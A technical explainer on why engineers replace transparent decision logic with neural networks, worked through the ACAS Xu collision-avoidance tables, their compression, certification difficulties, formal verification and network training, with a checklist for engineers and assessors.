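# How Limits on Memory, Speed, Power and Cost Lead Engineers to Replace Transparent Logic with Neural Networks

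## What is replaced, and what becomes harder to check

Many devices act on logic that their engineers can write out in full, such as a table of stored answers, a set of if-then rules, or a program that searches for the best action each time it runs. Even when this logic works well, it sometimes needs more memory than the device's computer has or more time than the task allows. Engineers can then train a neural network, a function whose many numerical weights come from training on examples, to imitate the logic and install the network instead. The network may take a thousandth of the space, but the people who have to judge whether the device is safe lose some of their ways of checking it.

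The main case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4 MB neural network to replace the system's table, which takes over 2 GB.

Limits on memory, time, money and power can force engineers to replace transparent logic with a neural network. Memory is the obvious limit for ACAS Xu. Time is another, since the system has one second between advisories and may have to handle up to 30 other aircraft in that second. A modern computer could hold the table, but certifying a new one for aircraft is slow and expensive, so money is also a limit. Power is the limit in an example from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report of a yearly contest between programs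 that prove properties of neural networks. One set of test networks in the contest recognises traffic signs using only weights of plus or minus one, a design meant for vehicles with little energy to spare.

### One small table, and three substitutes for it

Suppose a drone's software takes two inputs, the distance to another aircraft (the intruder) and the side it is on, and can issue three advisories. A lookup table stores a score for each advisory at each combination of inputs on a fixed grid. The software issues the advisory with the best score.

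| Distance | Intruder's side | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right | Advisory issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | left | −6 | −8 | −1 | turn right |
| 1 km | right | −6 | −1 | −8 | turn left |
| 3 km | left | 0 | −2 | −1 | clear of conflict |
| 3 km | right | 0 | −1 | −2 | clear of conflict |

These four rows contain all the logic, and a reader can check them by eye. The drone turns away from a close intruder and ignores a distant one. When the measured distance falls between grid points, the software uses the nearest row, so anything under 2 km counts as 1 km.

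A hand-written rule does the same job in one line: if the intruder is closer than 2 km, turn away from it; otherwise, do nothing.

An optimising controller would compute its answers instead of storing them. Each second it would take the current distance and side, predict where each advisory leads, and pick the best. A full-scale example from electricity grids is AC optimal power flow, a calculation that looks for the best generator settings within the limits of lines, generators and voltages. Ladner and colleagues describe contest entries that include networks that predict the solution instead of computing it. A prediction can break the limits, so the proving programs must bound the size of any violation.

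A neural network for the drone can be very small. Let $d$ be the distance in kilometres, and let $s$ be −1 for an intruder on the left and +1 for one on the right. Three units each take a weighted sum of the inputs and replace any negative result with zero (engineers call such a unit a ReLU):

$$h_1=\max(0,\,6-3d-4s),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,6-3d+4s),\quad h_3=\max(0,\,9-3d)$$

The scores are then $-h_3$ for clear of conflict, $-1-h_1$ for turn left and $-1-h_2$ for turn right. These formulas reproduce all twelve scores exactly from the four rows of the table. A patient person can find weights like these by hand. A full-size network has several layers of units, each feeding the next. Its training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error.

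For an intruder on the left at 2.5 km, the table rounds the distance to 3 km and gives clear of conflict. The network scores clear of conflict at −1.5 and a right turn at −1, so it gives a right turn. The network matches the table at every stored point, so an engineer who compared the two row by row would find no error, yet they disagree at every distance between 2 km and about 2.67 km. The network isn't obviously wrong, since the table's switch at 2 km is only an effect of rounding.

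### What ACAS Xu does

ACAS Xu uses the same idea with more inputs, seven in all: the distance and angle to the intruder, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are clear of conflict and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The grid has about 120 million states, each with five scores.

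Engineers computed those scores by dynamic programming rather than writing them by hand. The magazine Aerospace America explains the method for ACAS Xa, the sister system for crewed aircraft. The calculation works backwards from the closest point of approach. It finds the best action there, then steps back one second, lists the states that could lead to that point, and finds the best action in each, allowing for the chance that either aircraft speeds up, turns or climbs. It repeats this until it has covered the last 40 seconds before a possible collision.

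In flight the system finds the current state $s$ in the table and issues the advisory with the highest score $Q$:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Some accounts describe the system as storing a cost for each action and choosing the lowest, which is equivalent to storing scores and choosing the highest. In an example from Rosenkrans (2014), *ACAS X*, not alerting the pilot has a cost of 0.8 and levelling off has a cost of 0.1, so the system tells the pilot to level off.

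Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu considers several possible states, gives each a weight $b$, and chooses the advisory with the best weighted total of its scores, $\sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$. It can also combine the scores for several intruders into one decision. A replacement that kept only the best advisory for each state could do neither of these, because both require the scores.

### Inspectable, interpretable and verifiable

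An assessor needs to distinguish three properties that people often conflate when they call a table transparent and a network a black box. A component is inspectable if someone can list and check every input-output pair, whether or not anyone understands why the component produces those outputs. It is interpretable if a person can follow why it produces a given output. It is formally verifiable if a mathematical proof can settle whether a stated property holds for every input in a stated range.

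The drone's table has all three properties. The one-line rule is interpretable and easy to prove things about, but it accepts any distance, so there is no finite list of cases to check.

Rules also stop being interpretable as they pile up. TCAS II, which airliners carry and ACAS Xa is meant to succeed, runs on a long series of if-then statements. A systems engineer on the ACAS X project told Rosenkrans that "only a small set of people really understand the pseudocode". Changing one rule can force changes in others, so someone can read every line and still be unable to say what a change will do. After a collision over Germany killed 71 people in 2002, fairly minor changes to the logic took nearly 15 years to be shown safe and approved, according to Aerospace America.

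Engineers can read every score in the ACAS Xu table, but the scores are hard to interpret. The designers understand how the scores are computed. Rosenkrans reports that the ACAS X family counts a near mid-air collision as −1 and an alert as −0.01, and people can argue about whether an alert should matter a hundredth as much as a near-collision. But each score combines a great many possible futures, and engineers can't tell from the score alone which of them affected it most.

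Engineers can check decision logic exhaustively without understanding the reasons behind it. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) took a version of the tables with about 90 million states for each previous advisory and rewrote the decisions as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests. They turned the graphs into C code and found that it matched the tables at every entry. But the code runs to about 1.5 million lines, too many for anyone to read to learn the reasons for its decisions.

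A neural network, by contrast, can be opaque and still open to proof. For the drone network, the proof needs only school algebra. With the intruder on the left, $h_1$ becomes $\max(0,\,10-3d)$ and $h_2$ becomes $\max(0,\,2-3d)$. Since $h_1$ is never smaller than $h_2$, a left turn never scores better than a right turn. The two turns tie only beyond 3.3 km, where "clear of conflict" scores better than both. The network therefore never turns the drone towards an intruder on its left, at any distance, which no list of test cases could have shown.

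*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that does this kind of reasoning automatically for the prototype ACAS Xu networks. It treats the network as a system of equations and searches for an input that breaks the property. If no such input exists, the property holds. The same networks are still a standard test. The 2026 contest set 186 checks, drawn from ten properties and 45 networks, with about two minutes for each check.

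A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, though. When Boniol and colleagues tested the ten *Reluplex* properties on the tables themselves, four failed on at least one table, including some that the earlier work had proved for particular networks. Part of the mismatch may arise because the earlier proofs did not cover all 45 networks for every property. It is still unclear whether the table or the property should be the reference when the two disagree.

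### How engineers assure ordinary software, and where weights do not fit

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for its use. The main guide for aircraft software is DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which ranges from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic.

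For the drone's one-line rule, developers begin with a written requirement that the drone turn away from an intruder within 2 km. They refine it into detailed requirements, write code for each one, and keep records that link every requirement to its code and tests, in both directions. This is called traceability, and it lets an assessor find out what any line of code is for. Testers base their cases on the requirements, not the code, so they would try an intruder at 1 km on the left, one at 3 km on the right, and some at or near 2 km.

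Next they measure how much of the code those tests ran, because code with no requirement behind it may never run in a test based on requirements, and it could do something nobody intended. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives this reason in its discussion of the standard's previous edition.

Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires only that every statement has run. For example, suppose a program acts only if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 triggers the action, but it would also do so if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", so the test would miss that mistake. Level A software therefore has to meet a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The decision "A or B" takes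 three tests: only A true, only B true, and neither true.

Trained weights do not fit this routine. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel point out in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) that nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. In the drone network, a reader can still see that the 4 encodes the intruder's side, but the large ACAS Xu network has around 600,000 weights, and training adjusted them together.

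Code coverage fails for a different reason. A network's code is a short run of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, and what the network does depends on the numbers it reads in. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code of every network tested but activated no more than 34% of the units in any network, and 1.5% or less in three large image classifiers.

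DO-178C has a category for data that influences how a program behaves, such as configuration tables and databases. To use this category, developers must verify all the behaviour that results from the data. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network.

They avoid the traceability problem by staying at level D, where the objectives for detailed requirements do not apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) aimed for level C, but its compliance tables list traceability as practically infeasible and structural coverage as unrepresentative. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the standard methods are not sufficient above level C. That makes collision avoidance a hard case, because a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the intruder. A dedicated standard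 for machine learning in aviation was still a draft in October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

A big lookup table does not fit the routine very well either, because it too is a mass of numbers behind a few lines of code. A single lookup would run nearly all of those lines, and nobody traces 600 million scores to written requirements one by one. However, engineers can check a table completely. Once they have compared every entry with its source, no untested behaviour is left, because the software rounds every input to one of those entries. Engineers can also run a network through the same 120 million states, as Julian and colleagues did. But a network that accepts unrounded inputs also gives outputs between those states, as the drone network does at 2.5 km. For those outputs, the assessor needs a proof, or a design that rounds the inputs first.

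## Working out whether the limit rules out a table

An engineer who plans to replace a table with a network should first check that no table will fit. For ACAS Xu, a table of scores is too big for the memory the system's designers allowed, but a table that stored only the advisories would fit.

### How tables outgrow memory

A table has an entry for every combination of input values, so each new input multiplies its size. With $n$ inputs that each take $k$ values, the table has $k^n$ entries. The drone's table had two inputs with two values each, so it had four entries. With ten values per input, two inputs require 100 entries and seven require 10 million. Doubling the number of values for all seven inputs multiplies the number of entries by $2^7$, or 128.

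Real inputs take different numbers of values, and the total is their product. The ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues worked from have 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, 41 for distance, 39 for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds:

$$10\times 41\times 39\times 39\times 12\times 12 = 89{,}799{,}840$$

There is one such table for each of the five previous advisories, which makes about 449 million states in all.

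This growth also restricts the logic, because dynamic programming needs a grid too. Corteguera (2020), in *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy*, points out that current systems can use only a limited number of variables to describe an encounter.

A neural network's size depends on its number of weights. Each unit has one weight for every input or unit that feeds it, so an eighth input to a network with 50 units in its first layer adds only 50 weights, or 200 bytes. A finer grid adds no weights, but more complicated logic may need more units. Christensen and colleagues expect a full-scale collision-avoidance system to need larger networks than their test version.

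### The ACAS Xu sum

Dynamic programming produced a raw ACAS Xu table of hundreds of gigabytes. The designers then thinned the grid by removing states where the scores changed smoothly, which made the table about 180 times smaller. Julian and colleagues started from this thinned table, which takes four bytes for each score:

$$120{,}000{,}000\times 5\times 4\ \text{bytes} = 2.4\ \text{GB}$$

Thinning shrank the table by a factor of 180, so the raw table would have taken up about 430 GB. It also lost some information, so the table used as the reference for every replacement is already an approximation.

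Julian and colleagues aimed for less than 120 MB, a twentieth of the thinned table. With 120 million states, 120 MB allows one byte per state. Each state's five scores would have to share those eight bits, leaving less than two bits per score.

Published sizes for the table vary, partly because it has several versions. The five tables that Boniol and colleagues used take 944 MB each, or 4.7 GB together.

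### Where the memory limit comes from

Julian and colleagues write that there is "no formal limit" for storage on legacy avionics and that less than 120 MB would be sufficient. They don't derive the 120 MB figure, which is neither a regulation nor the capacity of a particular computer. They objected to a bigger computer because it would be expensive to certify, so the limit came partly from the cost of certification.

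Airborne hardware has its own assurance process. Guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), recognises the industry standard DO-254. In a 2008 conference paper, Lange estimated that following this standard raises costs by 25 to 400 percent. The estimate is old and very wide, and it concerns custom chips, so it is a poor guide to the price of a computer with more memory.

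Julian and colleagues don't give a price for that computer either. They also don't say what it would cost to assure the network, though they call the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented". Without both figures, nobody can tell whether the network was cheaper.

In 2026 Christensen and colleagues used a different limit, the 512 MB of memory in a flight management computer. That is working memory (RAM), which loses its contents when the power goes off. For the same computer models, GE Aerospace's *Flight Management Computer* (2024) lists 128 MB of flash, which is permanent storage. A table has to be stored permanently somewhere, so on this computer the tighter limit is 128 MB, close to the 2018 target.

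Some certified computers have much less memory. GE's compact model has 4 MB of RAM, 32 MB of flash and a 40 MHz processor. Boeing's *GE Aviation 176200-01-01 Flight Management Computer (FMC)*, a parts listing for the 737, describes it as an upgrade with twice the memory of its predecessor. GE Aviation's *Flight Management Computer (FMC)* (2018) lists the same memory figures as the 2024 sheet, so waiting for the product range to improve would not have helped. These models show how much memory certified computers tend to have, but they don't set the limit for ACAS Xu, because they handle navigation and flight planning and an unmanned aircraft may carry something quite different.

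The limit can be physical on a small drone. Boniol and colleagues tried four embedded boards and could not load the original tables on any of them.

Tables can still work on existing aircraft hardware. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, noted in a 2020 proposal that ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for crewed aircraft, works with the same hardware as existing systems. Its table is smaller than the uncrewed version's because it advises only on climbing and descending, and fairly simple compression was enough.

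### Shrinking the table of scores

The simplest way to shrink a table is to store each score in two bytes instead of four, a format called half precision. This brings the ACAS Xu table down to 1.2 GB, still ten times the target.

Kochenderfer and Monath (2013), in *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, combined half precision with block compression to shrink an earlier 534 MB collision-avoidance table, which held one block of scores for each state. They sorted the scores within each block, kept a separate list of which advisory each score belonged to, and stored identical blocks only once. Sorting can make different blocks identical. In the drone's table, the two close-range rows are −6, −8, −1 and −6, −1, −8. Both sort to −1, −6, −8, so they can share a block. The two distant rows also match after sorting, so the table needs two blocks instead of four.

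The method had a negligible effect on safety in simulation, and the software could still look up any state directly. LZMA, a general file-compression method, made the data smaller but did not allow direct lookups in real time. Block compression was enough for ACAS Xa, but the ACAS Xu tables for horizontal turns are much larger.

In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, looked for repetition on a larger scale. They split the ACAS Xu table into 25 tables, one for each pair of previous and current advisories. For each combination of position and speed, they found the lowest score across all values of the time input, subtracted it, and stored it in a smaller offset table. What remained was often nearly the same from one table to another, and tables for left turns often mirrored tables for right turns. They measured the difference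 between tables $i$ and $j$ as

$$d_{ij}=\frac{\sigma_{ij}}{(r_i+r_j)/2}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the absolute differences between matching entries, and $r_i$ is the range of scores in table $i$. Tables that differed by less than a chosen tolerance shared one copy. A looser tolerance left fewer copies, as these results show:

| Copies kept | Size | States with a changed best advisory | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters | Encounters with an alert |
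|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2.4 GB | none | 1.546 | 55.5% |
| 15 | 812.6 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% |
| 8 | 492.6 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 | 55.6% |
| 7 | 446.9 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% |
| 1 | 172.7 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% |

The version with eight copies behaves almost the same as the original. Merging one more pair saves 46 MB but changes about 6% of the advisories. Seven copies give a lower collision rate but many more alerts.

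This method also could never have met the 120 MB target, because the offset tables alone take 127 MB whatever the tolerance. Each copy adds about 45.7 MB. The version with eight copies would just fit within the 512 MB yardstick of 2026, but it would leave almost no room for other software. Its lookups are about 30% slower than in the plain table.

Julian and colleagues also tried approximations simpler than a neural network. A linear formula had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as guessing the average score every time. Decision trees did much better. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below some threshold, and ends at a leaf that stores average scores. Deeper trees are more accurate but take more memory. Trees of up to 100 MB had a policy error above 6%, against about 2% for the 2.4 MB network.

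This comparison somewhat favored the network. The tree-building program grouped states with similar scores, which doesn't guarantee that the states in a group share the same best advisory, while the network's training included an extra penalty for errors that could change the best advisory. Trees built with the same aim might have come closer to matching the network, but the gap was large, since the network was about 40 times smaller than the largest of these trees.

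### Storing only the advisory

A table can be far smaller if it drops the scores and keeps only the best advisory. Three bits are enough to number five advisories, because they allow eight combinations:

$$120{,}000{,}000\times 3\ \text{bits} = 45\ \text{MB}$$

This is well under the 120 MB target. Packing three advisories into seven bits, which works because $5^3=125$ is less than $2^7=128$, reduces the size to 35 MB. The policy error is zero, and an assessor can check every row.

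The small table fails because ACAS Xu needs the scores while it is flying. Suppose the drone's sensors can't settle how far away an intruder on the left is. The software gives a weight of 0.6 to 3 km and 0.4 to 1 km. The weighted scores are:

| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km, left (weight 0.6) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 km, left (weight 0.4) | −6 | −8 | −1 |
| Weighted total | −2.4 | −4.4 | −1.0 |

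The drone should turn right. A table of advisories would hold only "clear of conflict" for 3 km and "turn right" for 1 km. If the software followed the advisory for 3 km, the more likely state, it would do nothing. The table wouldn't show that missing a necessary right turn is much worse than making an unnecessary one.

Several intruders cause the same difficulty. If one is close on the left and another is close on the right, the stored advisories are "turn right" and "turn left", which contradict each other. With scores, the software can add both intruders' scores for each advisory, or prioritize the more threatening intruder. In the drone's table, the two turns tie at −9, and both score higher than "clear of conflict" at −12. A table with a finer grid could break the tie by giving the nearer intruder more extreme scores.

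ACAS Xu also adjusts the scores in flight. For example, after advising a strong turn, it lowers the scores for weak turns and "clear of conflict" so that the strong turn doesn't end too early. Engineers could apply a fixed adjustment like this before extracting the advisories, but they would have to rebuild the table whenever they retuned the system.

A system that looks up one state and issues one advisory needs none of this. A network for such a system should be compared with a plain table of advisories, which can be even smaller than the network. Christensen and colleagues built two simplified collision-avoidance systems from networks trained on the best advisory alone, each with a small table to correct the networks' errors. Both systems round their inputs to a grid and return only an advisory, so a plain array of advisories would behave identically. The table below compares the sizes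 they report with the size of that array, which uses three bits per state for the horizontal system and four for the vertical one, which has nine advisories.

| Simplified system | States | Networks with correcting table | Plain array of advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 4.76 MiB | 0.8 MB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 222.83 MiB | 18 MB |

Christensen and colleagues' systems save no memory compared with plain arrays for the same grids. The savings look large because they compare their systems with a 4 GiB table for the real ACAS X. They say that their systems only demonstrate a method, and the comparison might change at full scale. They estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu specification, with similar spacing, would have 1.2 billion states for each combination of time and previous advisory. With the 40 combinations in their horizontal system and three bits per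 state, a plain array would take about 18 GB. That would be far too big, so some form of compression would be necessary.

### Compressing the advisories exactly

A plain array uses three bits for every state, even where thousands of neighbouring states share an advisory. Boniol and colleagues use binary decision diagrams to exploit that repetition without changing any decision.

A diagram answers a yes-or-no question by testing one bit at a time, and the order of the tests affects its size. Suppose a drone should alert when an intruder is close and is also either fast or approaching. A full tree that checks all three conditions on every path contains seven tests. A diagram leaves out tests that make no difference and stores identical branches once. If it tests "fast" first, then "close", then "approaching", it needs four tests, because "close" appears on both branches. If it tests "close"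 first, it needs only three, because a distant intruder never triggers an alert.

To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues first numbered the grid values of each input and wrote the numbers in binary. The time input and the two speeds take four bits each, and the distance and the two angles take six each, for a total of 30 bits per state.

They used Gray code instead of ordinary binary for these numbers. Going from 3 to 4 flips all three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so when their codes differ in only one bit, the diagram can often skip testing that bit or merge the branches that follow it.

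Next they built one diagram for each advisory, which returns yes for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. They added the states in batches to limit memory use, and the software merged identical parts of the graph as it went.

The software also searched for a better order in which to test the bits. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, reordering cut the number of nodes (points where the diagram tests a bit) from 902,180 to 483,638. The new order starts with the bits that roughly locate an encounter and leaves most of the finer bits for later. The bits for the time input moved towards the end, which suggests that time affects the advisory less than the other inputs.

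Boniol and colleagues then checked that every state belonged to exactly one of the five diagrams. They could therefore delete the largest diagram, since its advisory applies to any state that belongs to none of the other four. They joined the remaining four into a single graph, with two extra bits at the top that select the advisory to test.

The diagrams compile to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB of code for each 944 MB table, or 11.9 MB for all five. Much of this reduction comes from leaving out the scores stored in the original tables. A fairer comparison is a plain array of advisories at three bits per state, which would take about 34 MB per table, 12 to 19 times as much as the diagrams. All five arrays would take 168 MB, which is over the 120 MB target that the diagrams easily meet.

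Speed is not an obstacle either. Boniol and colleagues timed the largest diagram and the matching networks on 10 million random states:

| Device | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest | Network, average | Network, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 0.45 µs | 2,640 µs | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs |
| BeagleBone Green | 7.4 µs | 5,786 µs | 514 µs | 16,358 µs |
| BeagleBone X15 | 2.9 µs | 1,064 µs | 72 µs | 5,267 µs |
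| RISC-V board | 5.4 µs | 404 µs | 279 µs | 4,574 µs |
| Kria KR260 | 3.1 µs | 188 µs | 199 µs | 1,400 µs |

On an FPGA, a type of programmable chip, the diagram took an average of 1.4 µs and at most 2.2 µs, but it used over 70% of the chip's built-in memory. The test program ran on the chip without an operating system, which may explain why the times varied so little.

The network timings are less convincing. The shortest time on the desktop was 0.009 µs, or about 36 clock cycles at 4 GHz, but these networks need 13,000 multiplications per answer. The measurement must be wrong somewhere, so it is uncertain how much faster the diagrams are than the networks. The diagrams' times are all far below the one second between advisories.

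The diagrams have the same weakness as the plain array, because they also drop the scores. Boniol and colleagues say their method supports a single intruder but can't directly handle several. The diagrams also can't weigh several possible states for one intruder. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding score information would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger, and they leave this as an open problem.

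Algebraic decision diagrams, an older kind, end in numbers instead of yes or no. Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues (2000) used them to solve decision problems with up to 34 billion states. *APRICODD* (St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier, 2000) describes an approximate version that needs much less time and space. It is unclear how well either would work for ACAS Xu. These diagrams save space when many states have exactly the same value, and the ACAS Xu scores often change gradually from one state to the next. Rounding the scores would create more matches but could also change which advisory is best.

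### A checklist for the engineer and the assessor

1. **Find the source of the limit.** Write it down as a number, say whether it applies to working memory or permanent storage, and subtract what other software uses. If nobody can say where the number came from, treat it as a preference.
2. **Price a bigger computer.** Include the cost of certifying it, and compare the total with the cost of assuring a network. A limit that exists only to avoid hardware certification may not be worth keeping.
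3. **List what the rest of the system reads from the table.** If it uses only the advisory, drop the scores. If it needs scores, ask how precise they must be to keep the advisories the same.
4. **Divide the memory by the number of states.** The result is the number of bits available for each state, and it quickly shows which formats can't fit.
5. **Question the grid.** See whether any input can take fewer values, and test what that does to the decisions. The ACAS Xu designers had already made their table 180 times smaller this way before anyone trained a network.
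6. **Measure the table in its most compact form.** Christensen and colleagues stored the corrections for their vertical system at about 280 bytes per entry, where 17 would do. They estimate that this one change would shrink the whole system from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB.
7. **Hold every option to the same standard.** If a 2% policy error is acceptable in a network, it is acceptable in a compressed table or a tree. If only exact agreement will do, the network needs something to correct its errors, and the memory for that counts towards its size.
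8. **Time each option on the real device under full load.** For ACAS Xu that means up to 30 intruders, with several possible states for each, inside one second. Use the longest time as well as the average.
9. **Repeat the exercise when the methods or the hardware change.** The diagrams appeared eight years after the 2018 network. A project that needs only advisories for a single intruder, and trusts its sensors, now has an exact option that takes 12 MB.

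## Training a network to stand in for the table

ACAS Xu needs its scores in flight, and the smaller versions of the score table were either still too big or too inaccurate. In 2016, Julian and colleagues first trained a neural network to replace the table, but it was very slow, and much of the 2018 work went into speeding it up.

### Turning the table into training examples

Each of the table's 120 million states is one training example. The network receives the seven numbers describing the state and should return the five scores stored for it. Before training, Julian and colleagues rescaled the inputs and scores to an average of zero and a range of one so that distances of tens of thousands of feet would not outweigh angles of a few radians.

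Training repeats one cycle many times. The program runs a batch of 65,536 states through the network and measures the errors with a formula called a loss function. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the table takes about 1,800 cycles. Julian and colleagues made 1,200 passes, which took four days on four graphics processors.

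They fixed the network's size in advance at about 600,000 weights, so that it would take up only a few megabytes, and settled the rest by trial. Of the five methods they tried for choosing the size of each training step, AdaMax made the network learn fastest. Six layers of units between input and output worked best, and adding more brought little improvement.

Engineers usually hold back some examples so they can test a network on cases it wasn't trained on. Here the table already lists every state on the grid, so the aim is just to memorise it. Christensen and colleagues used every state for both training and testing in their simplified systems, and report that earlier work did the same. This tests the network at every grid point, but not between them.

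### Penalising the errors that change an advisory

The usual loss for this kind of task is squared error. For each advisory, let $e$ be the network's score minus the table's score. Squared error adds up $e^2$, so it penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether the network's score is too high or too low.

That causes trouble when two advisories have similar scores. The first row below shows the scores in the drone's table for an intruder on the left at 3 km. The other rows show the scores from two imaginary networks.

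| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right | Advisory issued | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0 | −2 | −1 | clear of conflict | | |
| Network A | −0.6 | −2 | −0.4 | turn right | 0.72 | 115.2 |
| Network B | 0.6 | −2 | −1.6 | clear of conflict | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Both networks have the same squared error, but only network A gives the wrong advisory. In many states in the ACAS Xu table, the best two scores are close, so a small error can change which advisory scores best. A network trained on squared error reproduced the scores well but kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories.

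Another standard loss, cross-entropy, trains a network to pick the right answer but not to reproduce the scores. Julian and colleagues needed both, so they made squared error asymmetric. Their loss penalizes an error much more if it lowers the score of the best advisory or raises the score of another, because those errors can change the decision.

The 2018 paper describes this loss in words. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a formula for a slightly later version:

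$$\ell=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{best advisory too high, or another too low}\\[2pt] c\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{another advisory too high}\\[2pt] c\,(N-1)\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{best advisory too low}\end{cases}$$

Here $N$ is the number of advisories and $c$ is 40. The factor $N-1$ compensates for there being only one best advisory and $N-1$ others. ACAS Xu has five advisories, so the factor is four, which matches the 2018 description. The term $|e|$ is new in 2019. The slope of $e^2$ approaches zero as an error shrinks, so with $e^2$ alone, training has little effect on small errors, even though they can still reverse the order of two close scores. Adding $|e|$ keeps the slope steep when errors are small.

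The drone has three advisories, so $N-1$ is 2. Network A's score for "clear of conflict" is too low, which adds $40\times2\times(0.36+0.6)=76.8$ to its loss. Its score for the right turn is too high, which adds $40\times(0.36+0.6)=38.4$. The total is 115.2, or 160 times the loss for network B.

With the asymmetric loss, the ACAS Xu network kept 90–94% of the turning advisories. Its scores below the best one are less reliable. In the 2016 tests, Julian and colleagues found that the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, but its best two differed in 23.83%. These errors matter when the software adds up scores for several possible states or intruders, because a second-best advisory can then have the best total.

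If a system needs only the advisory, cross-entropy may be the better choice. Christensen and colleagues found that it cut the typical share of states given the wrong advisory at least tenfold compared with training on the scores, especially in small networks. However, they trained their score networks on ordinary squared error. They describe this as the loss Julian and Kochenderfer used, but the 2019 work used the asymmetric loss. It is therefore still unclear how cross-entropy compares with the asymmetric loss.

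Christensen and colleagues also note that bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction but are as far apart as possible as inputs, and the network has to give the same answer for both. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which removes the gap, but they haven't tested this.

### Too slow for thirty intruders

The first network took up 2.4 MB and had a policy error of 2.02%. Its typical error in a score was 0.92, about a twentieth of the scores' standard deviation.

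Julian and colleagues then simulated 1.5 million encounters with noisy sensors. When the network replaced the table, near mid-air collisions fell from 1.546 to 1.272 per 10,000 encounters. Alerts fell from 55.5% to 53.1% of encounters, and reversals, where the system switches the direction of a turn, fell from 0.74% to 0.69%.

The network solved the memory problem but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. A table lookup fetches stored numbers, while this network does about 600,000 multiplications for each state. One pass took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer. If the software faces 30 intruders and considers ten possible states for each, it needs 300 passes, which take 0.18 seconds on that computer. On a computer ten times slower, they take 1.8 seconds, which exceeds the one-second limit. The software also needs extra passes to look ahead and estimate how long an advisory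 will last.

How much slower the network is than a table lookup depends on the code. In 2016 the network took 0.32 milliseconds per pass, about 100 times as long as a lookup. A library for fast matrix arithmetic reduced that to 0.077 milliseconds, which was still about 24 times as long, and the engineers needed the network to be as fast as the lookup.

Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, which removes the connections with the smallest weights. They removed 2% at a time and retrained the network after each cut. Image-recognition networks can lose 90% of their connections without harm, but this network's policy error doubled after it lost 60%. Removing 60% of the multiplications can make a network at most 2.5 times faster, far short of the 50 times they needed, so they abandoned pruning.

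### Forty-five small networks

The successful approach divided the table among 45 small networks. The software runs only one network for each state, chosen by two of the seven inputs, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. There are five possible previous advisories, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes nine time intervals, so there is one network for each combination.

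Each network takes the other five inputs and has six layers of 45 units, followed by five outputs. Besides its weights, every unit has a constant that it adds to the sum, like the 9 in the drone network's $9-3d$. The total is

$$(5\times45+45)+5\times(45\times45+45)+(45\times5+5)=10{,}850$$

The three parts are the counts for the first layer, the next five layers, and the outputs. The 45 networks together have 488,250 weights and constants, which take up about 2 MB. The array therefore keeps the memory saving while cutting the work for each state by a factor of more than 50. Its final runtime was 0.97 times the table's.

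Training also became quicker. Each small network takes about two hours, and four graphics processors can train all 45 in a day.

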